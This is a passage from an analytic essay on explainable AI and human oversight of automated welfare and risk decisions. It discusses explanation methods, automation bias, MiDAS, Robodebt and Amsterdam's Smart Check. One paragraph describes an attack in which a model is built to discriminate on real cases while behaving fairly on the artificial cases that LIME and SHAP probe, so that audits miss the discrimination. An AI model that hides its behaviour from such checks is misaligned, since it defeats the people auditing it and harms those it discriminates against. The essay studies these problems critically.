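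The verdict on particular methods has since become less certain. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the images and the task. It used pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the label, so a trained network had to rely on a specific part of the picture. Guided backpropagation passed the checks on these pictures. Sarpong and Commey treat the checks as necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass them and still be uninformative.

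Researchers have used the same idea to find problems in mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal activity. One tool in this field is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks this activity down into features, only a few of which are active at a time. A language model can then label each feature from the texts that activate it. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to language models of many sizes, some trained and some with random weights. In many settings, features from the random models scored about as well on standard quality measures as those from the trained models. Heap and colleagues still consider these measures useful, but they want researchers to report a random baseline alongside them.

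Interventions give better evidence than labels. In causal tracing, researchers add noise to a model's internal activity until it gets a factual question wrong. They then restore the original values in one place at a time and note which restorations bring back the right answer. Early work concluded that factual knowledge is stored mainly in the middle layers, but later studies suggest that it is usually spread across the model. An analyst might use such methods to investigate a recurring fault, but they are of very little use to a caseworker deciding one claim.

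### When two explanations disagree

If the office runs two attribution methods on the same score, it may get two different lists of reasons. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used these methods at work. Twenty-two said they almost always ran more than one method, and 21 said they had often seen the methods disagree. One recalled a loan denial in which bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in the other.

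The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. With a neural network trained on COMPAS data, which has only seven inputs, 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods sometimes ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders. For news articles, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words. On images, LIME, which fits a simple linear model around a single case, agreed closely with SHAP about which regions mattered (a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement). Two gradient methods that worked pixel by pixel showed almost no correlation (0.001).

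Krishna and colleagues also showed conflicting explanations to practitioners and researchers and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to choose.

Much of the disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. *GRANITE* (2026) traces this mainly to two differences, in how methods divide credit among inputs that act jointly and in how they treat correlated inputs. Before calling the disagreement real, Sarpong and Commey recommend checking that both methods explain the same output using the same comparison, and that neither is affected by sampling error.

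Sampling error can be large. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) compared SHAP and LIME after sorting numerical inputs such as age into bins. LIME seemed less sensitive than SHAP to the binning, but its results for a single case also varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much, so sampling noise may have hidden a real change.

Changing the model can also change the reasons. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) applied SHAP to different types of model that made the same predictions and found different attributions. If the benefits office switched suppliers, a claimant could get the same decision as before but with different reasons, even if each explanation was faithful to its own model.

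Explanation methods can be made to agree, but this may not help much. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats the amount of disagreement as something developers can adjust during training. *XALIGN* (2026) points out that agreement is evidence that an explanation is not a quirk of one technique, but not proof that the relationship the model learned is correct or causal.

For accountability, the freedom to choose among explanation methods is a bigger worry than the disagreement between them. An office that faces a complaint could try several methods and send the claimant the list that looks best. A dishonest developer could also build a model that fools the methods, as Slack and colleagues demonstrated in an attack that Sarpong and Commey describe. LIME and a common version of SHAP test a model on artificial cases, many of which don't resemble any real person. The attackers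 trained a model that discriminated on realistic cases but not on the artificial ones, so the explanations didn't reveal the discrimination.

### Faults that explanations have exposed

Explanations have also uncovered faults that ordinary accuracy tests missed. In 2021, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee examined neural networks that appeared to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The networks did well on new images from the same sources as their training data, but much worse on images from elsewhere. Saliency maps highlighted areas outside the lungs, including the lettered markers that technicians use to show left and right. The images of infected and uninfected patients came from different collections, so these markers helped the networks distinguish the two groups. An earlier image classifier had learned to recognise horses by a copyright tag on the horse pictures.

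In both cases a person had to recognise that the highlighted area was irrelevant to the question. That is easy with a copyright tag. A shortcut is much harder to spot when the highlight falls on the right part of the picture, because the map shows which area the network used but not how it used it. Rudin gives the example of a photograph of a dog, where the maps supporting "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same. People also remember the successes, and nobody has counted the shortcuts that went unnoticed because the map looked reassuring.

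### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks developers should stop explaining opaque models in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable ones instead. She argues that an explanation that matched the model in every case would be equivalent to the model, so nobody would need the original. Any separate explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases. If it matches the model in 90% of cases, a caseworker cannot tell whether the claim she is reviewing is in the other 10%.

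Even an explanation that reproduces every output can misdescribe how the model works. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may well not depend on race, except through the correlation of race with age and criminal history. (This would not make the scores fair. It would mean that ProPublica had found a pattern in the outputs, not a rule inside the tool.)

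Rudin argues that interpretable models can be as accurate as opaque ones, at least for structured data with meaningful inputs. Many people accept opaque models because they expect them to be more accurate. COMPAS requires more than 130 factors, yet a model with three rules, based on age and the number of past crimes, predicts new arrests about equally well. Long forms are also more likely to contain mistakes. If staff mistype 1% of answers, about 73% of 130-question forms will contain at least one error. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Larger gains came from reading the models to find errors in the data, then correcting them. She thinks opaque models survive partly because companies can charge for them, which would be hard with three rules that anyone can copy.

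Critics focus mostly on accuracy. Krishna and colleagues state the common view that complex models such as deep neural networks often perform better than simple ones. Where they do, London's warning about harm to patients applies. Rudin's best examples use tabular data. She accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, but believes developers can build some interpretability into those models too. Nobody has a three-rule model that can replace a language model for reading a claimant's letter. But a benefits office that scores people on a few dozen recorded facts should try a simple model before it buys an opaque one.

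Rudin's claim that explanations must be wrong applies to explanations that imitate the model, which Shapley contributions don't do. Analysts can calculate these contributions exactly for the points table and for large collections of decision trees, so a contribution can be correct and still leave out most of the model. Rudin suggests calling many explanations "summaries of predictions". A summary may be all a caseworker needs to decide which document to check first, but a tribunal needs the rule itself to determine whether the office applies the same one to all claimants.

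Interpretable models don't guarantee good oversight either. Krishna and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which supposedly interpretable models made people less able to notice and correct mistakes. The points table would still give 6 points to a woman who moved twice to escape a violent partner, although she could see that each move adds 3 points and contest it.

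## Is human oversight enough when nobody can see why the system decided?

Suppose the benefits office buys its fraud model from a supplier that keeps how it works secret. The caseworker's screen now shows a name, a score of 91, and buttons to confirm or clear the flag. She can still phone the claimant, look up payroll records and override the model. But she doesn't know what the score is based on, so she has no reason to check one thing rather than another.

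### How review becomes rubber-stamping

A stated reason gives a reviewer something to test. If the caseworker knew that the score came mostly from an income mismatch, she could call the employer and perhaps settle the matter in ten minutes. With only a score, she has to review the whole claim, which might take an hour. If she receives 30 flags in a seven-and-a-half-hour day, she can investigate seven properly and has half an hour left for the other 23.

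Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, sees the same difficulty in the oversight of Gmail's spam protection. According to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), he told the *Financial Times* that the human overseers must review many cases quickly and may not, in any case, be good at judging which accounts to ban.

The caseworker will probably confirm most of the 23, because a number calculated from thousands of past claims seems more reliable than her own hunch. How often people agree with a system also depends surprisingly little on how accurate they believe it is. Buijsman describes a 2019 experiment by Yin and colleagues in which participants who believed a model was 95% accurate agreed with it 81% of the time, while those who believed it was 60% accurate still agreed 75% of the time. In a 2024 experiment by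 Klingbeil and colleagues, people making risky financial choices followed advice because it came from an AI, even when it contradicted the information in front of them and their own assessment.

Disagreeing may also be riskier for her than agreeing, even if the office doesn't ask for a report when she overrides the system. If she clears a claimant who later proves dishonest, her manager will find her name on the override. If she confirms a wrong flag, she can say that she followed the system, and she may never hear about the mistake unless the claimant appeals.

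Here, a conscientious caseworker with 15 minutes for a claim that needs an hour would do much the same as a careless one. Psychologists usually treat automation bias as a lapse of attention, but telling her to be more vigilant would not give her the time she needs.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority began using a risk model in 2013 to score applications for childcare benefit. Officials reviewed the applications with the highest scores. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that these officials received no information about why the model had given an application a high score.

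One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. An official who knew this could have objected to it, or at least discounted a score that seemed to rest on it. One who saw only that the application was high-risk could do neither, and might reasonably have taken the score as a sign that the parent had something to hide. The authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, and the Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

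The model was only part of what went wrong. The authority also reclaimed a whole year's benefit over small paperwork mistakes, which left some families owing tens of thousands of euros. Explaining a risk score would not have changed that policy.

### Fraud findings in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency went further and removed the reviewer from many cases. Its computer system, MiDAS, compared benefit claims with employers' wage reports and issued fraud findings. Government Technology reports that MiDAS did so without human backup from October 2013 to August 2015.

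Northern Express, a Michigan newspaper, describes the case of a claimant named Martin, who worked part-time while collecting a total of $2,000 in unemployment benefits. Her employer paid her every two weeks, so she halved each payment and declared that as her weekly income. The employer reported what she had actually earned each week. The figures didn't match, so MiDAS classified her claim as fraudulent. She paid some of the penalties out of fear, and the state took her income tax refund.

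The agency later re-examined all the fraud findings from this period that claimants had not appealed. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final count:

| How the agency reached the finding | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer program alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer program, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

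(People often quote an error rate of 93% for MiDAS. The Associated Press (2017) gave that figure for an earlier, partial review of computer-only cases. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* has the counts behind it, 20,965 of 22,427.)

The table shows that 44% of the findings were still wrong after an investigator had dealt with them. It does not establish that investigators cut the error rate in half, because the agency did not choose at random which cases to refer to them, and the referred cases may have been stronger from the start. The investigators could have caught a great many errors or only a few.

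Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) says these investigators' cases included staff involvement and contact with the claimant. The reasons for the reversals help explain why this was not enough. About halfway through the review, the agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reported that 72% of the reversals involved the same practice, in which the agency took the wages an employer reported for a whole quarter and spread them evenly over the weeks.

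Suppose a woman earns $650 a week for the first six weeks of a quarter, loses her job, and claims benefits for the remaining seven. Her employer reports $3,900 for the quarter. Averaged over the quarter's 13 weeks, that is $300 a week, so she seems to have hidden $300 of earnings in each week she claimed benefits. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this averaging.

An investigator could have avoided the mistake by asking which weeks the woman worked, but only if the investigator realized that the weekly figure was an average. Michigan's problem therefore differed slightly from the Dutch one. The averaging was an ordinary agency practice, not something hidden in a neural network, and people who accept a system's assumptions will repeat its errors even if they can see how it works. In another 15% of the reversals, the agency reached the claimant and learned something new.

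According to the agency's final report, most of the reversals concerned people who had been overpaid but had not meant to defraud anyone. Comparing wage records can reveal an overpayment, but someone has to consider the claimant's side to decide whether she meant to commit fraud.

Appeals did little to alert the agency to the errors. Claimants appealed only 4,955 of the findings from this period, or about 7%. About 70% of the 62,784 findings they didn't appeal turned out to be wrong.

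### Green's critique of oversight policies

Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) examines 41 policies that prescribe such oversight. Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, some emphasise officials' discretion to depart from an algorithm's advice, and others require "meaningful" human involvement. Green found that they share the unexamined assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively.

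Green argues that the evidence contradicts this, which makes the policies worse than useless. If a government can answer every worry about a faulty algorithm by promising that an official will check its output, it has less reason to fix the algorithm or decide against using it. The policies give the public a false sense of security and help agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm the algorithm causes.

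Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) call this practice "humanwashing", by analogy with "greenwashing". Their position paper, *Humanwashing*, contains no new experiments. They suggest asking anyone who advertises a "human in the loop" what effect the human has on decisions and what evidence shows this. If the human has no evident effect, they say, the phrase is probably humanwashing.

Green would replace human oversight with institutional oversight as the main safeguard. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its proposed human oversight would work. The public would then have to review and approve this justification through a democratic process.

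His verdict on human overseers seems too sweeping. Call workers in Allegheny County noticed many scores that were too low because they had heard the phone call and could see the records. But that is a reason to accept his remedy, since nobody could have known it without studying those workers in that job. The evidence he asks for is also not very expensive to gather. If Michigan had re-investigated a random sample of 200 findings that an investigator had handled, it would have learned the reversal rate to within about seven percentage points. An agency that ran such a check in the first months could have stopped long before it had tens of thousands of cases to undo.

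### When a better system makes people less careful

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether a more accurate system would solve the problem by making less depend on the overseer. He hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 applications each for a software job, and asked them to judge only the applicants' mathematical ability. He knew the right answers because he had built the applications from an international survey that measured people's skills.

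The recruiters worked either with no AI or with one that was about 75% accurate, about 85% accurate, or perfect. Those with an AI knew how accurate it was. All the recruiters practised on 12 applications with feedback and could earn a bonus for accuracy. On the remaining 32 applications, those with the 85% system did worse than those with the 75% system, spent less time on each application, and followed the recommendation more often.

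Most retellings overstate the finding. Recruiters with either system did better than recruiters with none. The text reports a significant difference between the two systems only on a score that accounts for the recruiters' stated confidence, not on the number of correct decisions. Most of the worse system's advantage came from more experienced recruiters. The main results exclude the 19 of 181 recruiters who failed an attention check, though Dell'Acqua says that including them doesn't change the results.

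His explanation is more useful than the size of the effect. He models a recruiter who can either accept the machine's verdict or make an effort and find the right answer herself. Say a correct decision is worth 1 to her and the effort costs 0.2. She will make the effort only when the machine's chance of being wrong is more than 0.2. In a simplified version, each machine is equally sure of all its verdicts:

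| Chance that the machine is right | Chance that it is wrong | Does she check? | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | Yes | 100% |
| 85% | 15% | No | 85% |
| 100% | 0% | No | 100% |

Her choice makes sense, because the 85% machine gives her 0.85 for no effort, while checking would leave her with 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Her employer, who wants correct decisions and doesn't have to make the effort, would be better off with the 70% machine. The model unrealistically assumes that effort always produces the right answer, but Dell'Acqua argues that the same tension would remain without that assumption.

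The experiment did not vary whether recruiters saw reasons, but in the model, opacity might matter because it can make checking harder. If the caseworker has to reconstruct the whole claim to check a score, the effort of checking might rise from 0.2 to 0.35. She would then stop checking the 70% machine as well and catch none of its errors.

Warning people about a system may not restore their attention. Buijsman describes a 2023 study of Boston Consulting Group consultants who used GPT-4 on a business problem for which it lacked some of the context. Those who used it without training did 16% worse than colleagues who worked without it, and those who were first briefly trained to use it did 29% worse. GPT-4 is an old model, but people may well over-trust newer ones for the same reasons.

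### Advice that people cannot judge

People can also fail by ignoring a system. The usual example is the hotel-review experiment in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer et al., 2023), where accuracy fell from 55.5% to 53.9% after people saw the AI's advice. Those figures come from 100 participants who each judged 16 reviews and received no explanations.

Buijsman takes this to mean that people wasted the advice of a system that was 86% accurate. That was its general accuracy, but for the experiment the researchers deliberately chose reviews so that it was right on only half of them. A participant who followed all its advice would have scored 50%, so some reluctance was sensible.

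Participants were almost as likely to take bad advice from the AI as good advice. They switched to its answer 30% of the time when they were wrong and it was right, and 28% of the time when they were right and it was wrong.

This also accounts for the small drop in accuracy. A participant would start with about 8.9 correct answers out of 16. If her first answers were equally accurate whether the advice was right or wrong, the advice would be wrong for about 4.4 of these, and she would lose about 1.2 of them by switching 28% of the time. The advice would be right for about 3.6 of her wrong answers, and she would correct about 1.1 of them by switching 30% of the time.

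The participants were online workers judging a task that people are notoriously bad at, so a trained caseworker might do better. But she is in a similar position if she has a verdict and no way of telling whether to believe it in this case. Explanations may not give her a way to tell. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), for example, people overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of trials without explanations and 37.7% with them.

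### The case for relying on reliability

Several philosophers think this search for reasons is a mistake, because a system with a good enough record deserves trust even if nobody can explain it. Buijsman sets out three versions of this view.

Durán and Jongsma call their view computational reliabilism. In addition to a high test score, it requires that developers have specified, coded and maintained the system properly, and that its output make sense as a guide to the decision. A program that rates people's criminality from photographs of their faces would fail these requirements even if it did well on test data, because experts have good grounds to deny that faces reveal criminality.

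London points out that doctors often can't explain why their treatments work. If they chose a less accurate system because it was easier to explain, London warns, some patients could go undiagnosed and others could have tests they didn't need.

Krishnan argues that people can get what they want from explanations in other ways. Reliability is enough to justify believing a system's output. To prevent discrimination, people can compare outcomes across groups and correct the model without looking inside it. If a person and a system disagree, she thinks it can be enough to know which features the system used.

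The Dutch tax authority could have checked for discrimination by comparing how often it flagged Dutch and foreign parents, without explaining any individual score. A caseworker who reads explanations one at a time might never notice the difference in rates.

The argument from outcomes is also strong in the benefits office. Suppose an opaque model wrongly stops 20 honest claims in every 1,000 and a transparent one wrongly stops 50. With the transparent model, 30 more honest households in every 1,000 would lose their rent money, and it's hard to see how a clear explanation would make up for that. Buijsman connects this with John Rawls's idea of imperfect procedural justice. A criminal trial sometimes convicts the innocent, but we accept its verdicts because it reaches the right result often enough.

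None of this excuses Michigan, because reliabilists ask for proof that a system is reliable, and the agency had not shown this for MiDAS when it let the system issue accusations against people.

### Why an accurate system may not be enough

Buijsman first replies that an accurate system doesn't guarantee accurate decisions, because the person making them may reject good advice or stop paying attention.

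A reliabilist would answer that if the model makes fewer errors alone than with a caseworker, the office should let it decide alone. The bail study in which 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm would support this. Buijsman's argument applies only where someone requires a human decision-maker, as the law often does.

It also relies on explanations that mostly don't exist yet. He admits that the common kinds, such as lists of important inputs, have improved people's decisions little or not at all. But study participants who saw them were also no better at predicting what the system would do next, so he thinks the explanations didn't help them understand the system, and that the studies are therefore weak evidence about how real understanding would affect decisions. He may be right, but an office still can't fix its oversight just by adding a chart of important inputs to the screen.

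Buijsman's second argument, about correcting errors, seems stronger. A claimant who sees the data can point out that her employer reported the wrong wages. But she may accept all the facts and object to what the office concluded from them, and to do that she needs to know its reasoning. Buijsman considers a proposal by Henin and Le Métayer that would let her suggest a different dividing line between accepted and rejected cases, which could be tested against the system's own. But with an opaque model, nobody knows exactly where the existing line is or why the new one would be better.

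Developers face a similar problem. When Tesla's software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, anyone could guess the cause from the colour and shape, but the causes of subtler faults can't be guessed this way. Buijsman concedes that it may be partly wishful thinking to expect explanations to lead to precise repairs, because developers often have few options beyond retraining the model. He also concedes that if an opaque system still leads to better decisions despite these difficulties, he has no argument against it based on outcomes.

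The Michigan case supports his point about correction, with a qualification. The wrong findings could not be ended until somebody knew that the agency was averaging quarterly wages. But one published sentence about the practice would have been enough, without a separate explanation of each of the 62,784 cases.

### Reasons owed to the person affected

Other philosophers would ask for reasons even if giving them improved nothing. Vredenburgh, as Buijsman summarises her, derives a right to explanation from a right to informed self-advocacy. People need to understand the rules that govern them to plan their lives, and to understand past decisions to challenge mistakes or unfairness. She values people's ability to do this themselves, as well as having the problems corrected.

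Lazar argues from political legitimacy. An organisation that uses AI to make decisions about people has power over them, and in a democracy it must exercise that power by a proper procedure and with proper authority. An organisation that made perfect decisions but never explained them would still fall short of this standard, as a wise and kind dictator would.

An office could meet part of this demand without explaining individual outputs. Buijsman points to proposals that organisations publish a system's goals, how the designers turned them into specifications, how well it performs and what biases it has. With this information, claimants could object to the system as a whole, but a woman who has lost her benefit would still not know why.

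How much these arguments weigh against accuracy probably depends on the decision. A patient with a dangerous infection may gladly give up an explanation for a better chance of survival. But a person accused of fraud may be the only one who can answer the accusation, because it concerns what she did and intended, and she can't answer it if all she is given is a score of 91.

### Explaining the decision instead of the model

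Buijsman's requirement that people be able to explain the final decision leaves room for opaque systems, provided that the system's output isn't simply a draft of that decision. He gives three examples:

- A system for suspected sepsis doesn't tell doctors whether a patient has it. It suggests possible diagnoses and the tests that would best reduce the uncertainty, and the doctors base their decision on the test results.
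- In a Swedish breast-screening trial, one radiologist and one AI system examined the images independently, where two radiologists would normally do so. If either saw signs of cancer, the woman went for further tests.
- At a health insurance company, an AI system pays the claims that it scores highly enough. An employee evaluates the rest without AI help, and hears only that they are complicated cases that need human attention.

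The insurer's arrangement would suit the benefits office. The model would approve low-risk claims automatically, and a caseworker would investigate the rest without seeing their scores. She would still phone the claimant, discover the payroll error behind the score of 91, and pay the claim. If she found real undeclared wages instead, she could stop the payment and name the wages, the weeks and the rule. A tribunal could check all of that without knowing anything about the model.

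The caseworker must have enough time, though. If the model holds back 100 of the 1,000 claims the office receives each month, she needs about 13 working days to spend an hour on each. If it holds back 400, she needs 53 days and will go back to taking shortcuts. She will also realise that the model has flagged every claim on her desk as suspicious. The office could make her less inclined to assume that a claim is bad by mixing in some low-risk claims at random, without telling her which they are. If she stopped these as often as the flagged ones, that would also suggest the model was no use.

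The proposal deals less well with the choice of whom to investigate. Buijsman treats the rejection of an insurance claim as the decision people need to be able to contest. But an investigation can hold up someone's rent for weeks, and the office would still be choosing its targets for reasons nobody could state. The woman who moved twice to escape a violent partner might be investigated every time she applied. In the Netherlands, nationality entered the process at the selection stage. The group comparisons Krishnan recommends would help the office discover such a pattern, but this woman still wouldn't know why it had picked her.

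A decision can also be fully explainable and still be wrong. A Michigan investigator could have told the woman in the wage example that her employer had reported $3,900, that this came to $300 a week, and that she had declared nothing for seven of those weeks. Anyone can follow this reasoning, and the woman could have refuted it with her last payslip if the agency had shown her the reasoning in time. Martin, who had mistakenly halved a fortnightly pay packet, learned the details of the claim against her only at the very end.

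## Is explanation enough when nobody uses judgement on it?

Australia's government made Michigan's averaging mistake on a much larger scale. Its debt-recovery scheme, known as Robodebt, began with trials in 2015 and used averaging until November 2019. Its central rule can be stated in one sentence. The scheme divided the income an employer reported equally among the fortnights of a period and reclaimed any benefit above what a person with that fortnightly income should have received.

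Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the tax year, then loses her job and lives on benefits for the other 13. She truthfully declares no income while she is on benefits. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the year, which comes to A$1,000 for each of the 26 fortnights. To put a figure on the debt, suppose that the full benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100. (The real formula was more complicated.)

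| Per fortnight | While she worked | While she was on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged income | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | A$0 | A$600 |
| Benefit allowed on the averaged income | not applicable | A$150 |
| Supposed overpayment | A$0 | A$450 |

Over 13 fortnights the supposed overpayment is A$5,850, and the scheme's 10% penalty brings her bill to A$6,435.

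The employer's figure is correct and anyone can check the division. But Australian law based benefits on what people earned in each fortnight, so that help reached them when they needed it. Averaging gives the right answer only for someone with steady earnings. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* points out that students were especially likely to suffer from it, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. Employers didn't have to report the period of work more precisely than the tax year. If the woman's employer had given the date she left, the system could have divided her wages by 13 and found no debt.

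### What the department stopped checking

Before the scheme, the Department of Human Services treated a mismatch between tax and benefit records as a reason to look further, according to the overview by the Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Each year the department's compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files with the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer would read the file, contact the recipient and, if that didn't settle the matter, require the employer to provide more detailed payment records. An officer who did this for the woman in the example would have learned when she lost her job.

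Under Robodebt, she had to do that work herself. She would get a letter with her employer's figure and an instruction to go online and explain the discrepancy. Staff left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to use the website. She might need payslips from five years earlier, although the department's site had told people to keep them for six months. If she didn't reply, the system averaged her income. It could also do this if she logged on and confirmed her employer's figure, which was correct. Nobody warned her what the department would do with her answer.

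In the 2015 Robodebt trials, only about 40% of people contacted the department. It went ahead anyway, and from September 2016 it sent out 20,000 letters a week, matching the number of files its officers used to review in a year. By late January 2017 it had used income averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online process. Whatever staff were formally supposed to review, the Commission found "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating and notifying these debts (quoted in AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt*, 2023).

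### The people who understood the rule

Robodebt is an imperfect example of explanation without judgement, because the debt notices did not explain the debts. If the notice had explained the averaging, the woman might have been able to reply simply that she had worked only until December. But people inside government understood the rule, and the scheme still continued for years.

In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, warned that averaging might be inconsistent with the law. The 2015 Cabinet proposal didn't mention averaging and included the false claim that the way officials assessed income would not change. After many press reports of wrong debts, the Commonwealth Ombudsman examined the scheme's business rules. In April 2017 he reported that the rules produced accurate debts from the available information and reflected the legal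 requirements. He had seen the 2014 advice but decided not to raise whether the law allowed averaging.

Some members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal did act on the flaw, setting aside debts because averaging alone could not prove what somebody had earned. The Department of Human Services followed the tribunal's directions in those cases but continued to average other people's incomes. It could ignore the decisions more easily because the tribunal didn't publish them.

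Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford describe this gap in *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), which criticises the idea that seeing inside a system is enough to govern it. They list ten limits of transparency. One is that disclosure can be disconnected from power, so that people see a problem but cannot make anyone respond. Another is that transparency leaves individuals to find the information, interpret it and work out what to do. The tribunal members understood averaging well, but each had power over only the debt in front of them. The Ombudsman could have challenged the whole scheme in public, so in his case the missing element was judgement more than power.

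In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018), Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas distinguish rules that are too complicated to follow from rules that people can follow but can't make sense of. Describing a rule helps only with the first problem, and even a rule that makes intuitive sense may lack a justification. Averaging was dangerous partly because it sounds reasonable, and its fault appears only when someone compares it with the purpose of the benefit. Selbst and Barocas therefore want developers to document the choices behind a system so that other people can assess them.

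For Robodebt, such a record would have had to address the 2014 legal advice. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made a similar recommendation, that legal advice on whether a new policy needs a change in the law should accompany the proposal when it goes to ministers.

### An explainable model in Amsterdam

Amsterdam gave far more thought to fairness when it began designing Smart Check in 2019, a model that would select welfare applications for investigation. It used an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate contribution from each input (and sometimes from pairs of inputs), so people can see how each one raises or lowers a score. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the model had 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses on file. The designers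 left out gender, nationality and age.

The city also planned for human oversight. According to its entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, an enforcement officer would check every flag before a colleague investigated, and a third employee would make the final decision. Staff would receive training and written instructions to prevent automation bias.

The Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and advocates, was not persuaded. Its comments led the city to drop some inputs, including age. But in March 2022 the council asked the city to stop the experiment, arguing that it affected citizens' fundamental rights. Only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so the council considered it disproportionate to run an algorithm on every applicant. Explaining how the model scored people could not answer this objection, which is the kind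 Selbst and Barocas have in mind.

The first test results came two months later. The city had run the model on past applications and asked experts to reinvestigate those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* audited the model and gives these figures for the original version:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
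|---|---|---|
| Share whom the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share whom it wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share flagged among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Three of these measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, while the third row suggests that a flag was less reliable when the applicant was Dutch. The city chose the measure in the second row as its test of fairness because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups.

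To reduce the gap, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applicants whose cases had deserved investigation, they gave less weight to people with non-Western nationalities and more to people with Western ones. They did the reverse for cases that had not deserved it. The difference in wrongful flags between the two groups almost disappeared. But Lighthouse found that the share of flags that were wrong now differed more between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, and that the model had become less fair to parents.

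In mid-2023 the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications. It was supposed to reduce investigations, but it flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be justified. Lighthouse suggests that the extra flags arose because the threshold was probably too low. More than half of the training cases had been worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. The model's bias had also reversed, which was harder to explain. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

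The model's curves could show how a second address changed an applicant's score, but the number of women it wrongly flagged also depended on who applied and whether their paperwork was in order. The city could get these results only by investigating applications and counting the mistakes.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council that he was stopping the pilot. He later said that he would have found a biased algorithm very difficult to justify, and that other parties would rightly have criticised him for it. The project manager had wanted about another year to improve the model. By then the city had spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants.

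Applicants may not have gained from the decision. The city went back to caseworkers, who were also more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, according to its own analysis. Pulitzer Center quotes Loek Berkers, one of the model's developers, as finding it difficult that the city simply returned to a biased process. His complaint is fair, but it is not an answer to the Participation Council, which had long called the existing process discriminatory too.

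The city's public register is a small example of the risk of relying on disclosure. It lists Smart Check as "out of use", but the description, last changed in September 2025, still includes the claim that the model selects applications better than staff and treats most groups more equally. A resident could learn from the register which data the model used, but not how the pilot turned out.

### Choosing the explanation that suits you

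Amsterdam chose its fairness measure openly and gave reasons. An organisation that wants to win an argument could choose an explanation in private.

In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), Sebastian Bordt, Michèle Finck and colleagues argue that people usually demand explanations when there is a conflict. When a bank refuses a loan, for example, it wants an explanation that ends the complaint, while the applicant wants one that helps her contest the refusal. The bank has the model and chooses the explanation method, its settings and the baseline for comparison. Different choices can produce different lists of reasons for the same refusal, so the bank can pick a convenient list without saying anything false.

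The benefits office could do the same with its points model. If it expected trouble over penalising people who move, it could choose the comparison that ranks late filings first. The claimant couldn't prove this explanation wrong, because its numbers would be correct.

An outside examiner with access to the model could discover the other lists. But Bordt and colleagues point out that someone with that access can test the model for discrimination directly and hardly needs the office's explanation. This seems right for regulators and for courts with technical help. The argument is weaker for models simple enough to publish, because the claimant could read the points table and choose her own comparison. A regulator could also fix the method and comparison in advance, which would remove most of the office's freedom, although somebody would still have to defend that choice.

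### Choosing not to look

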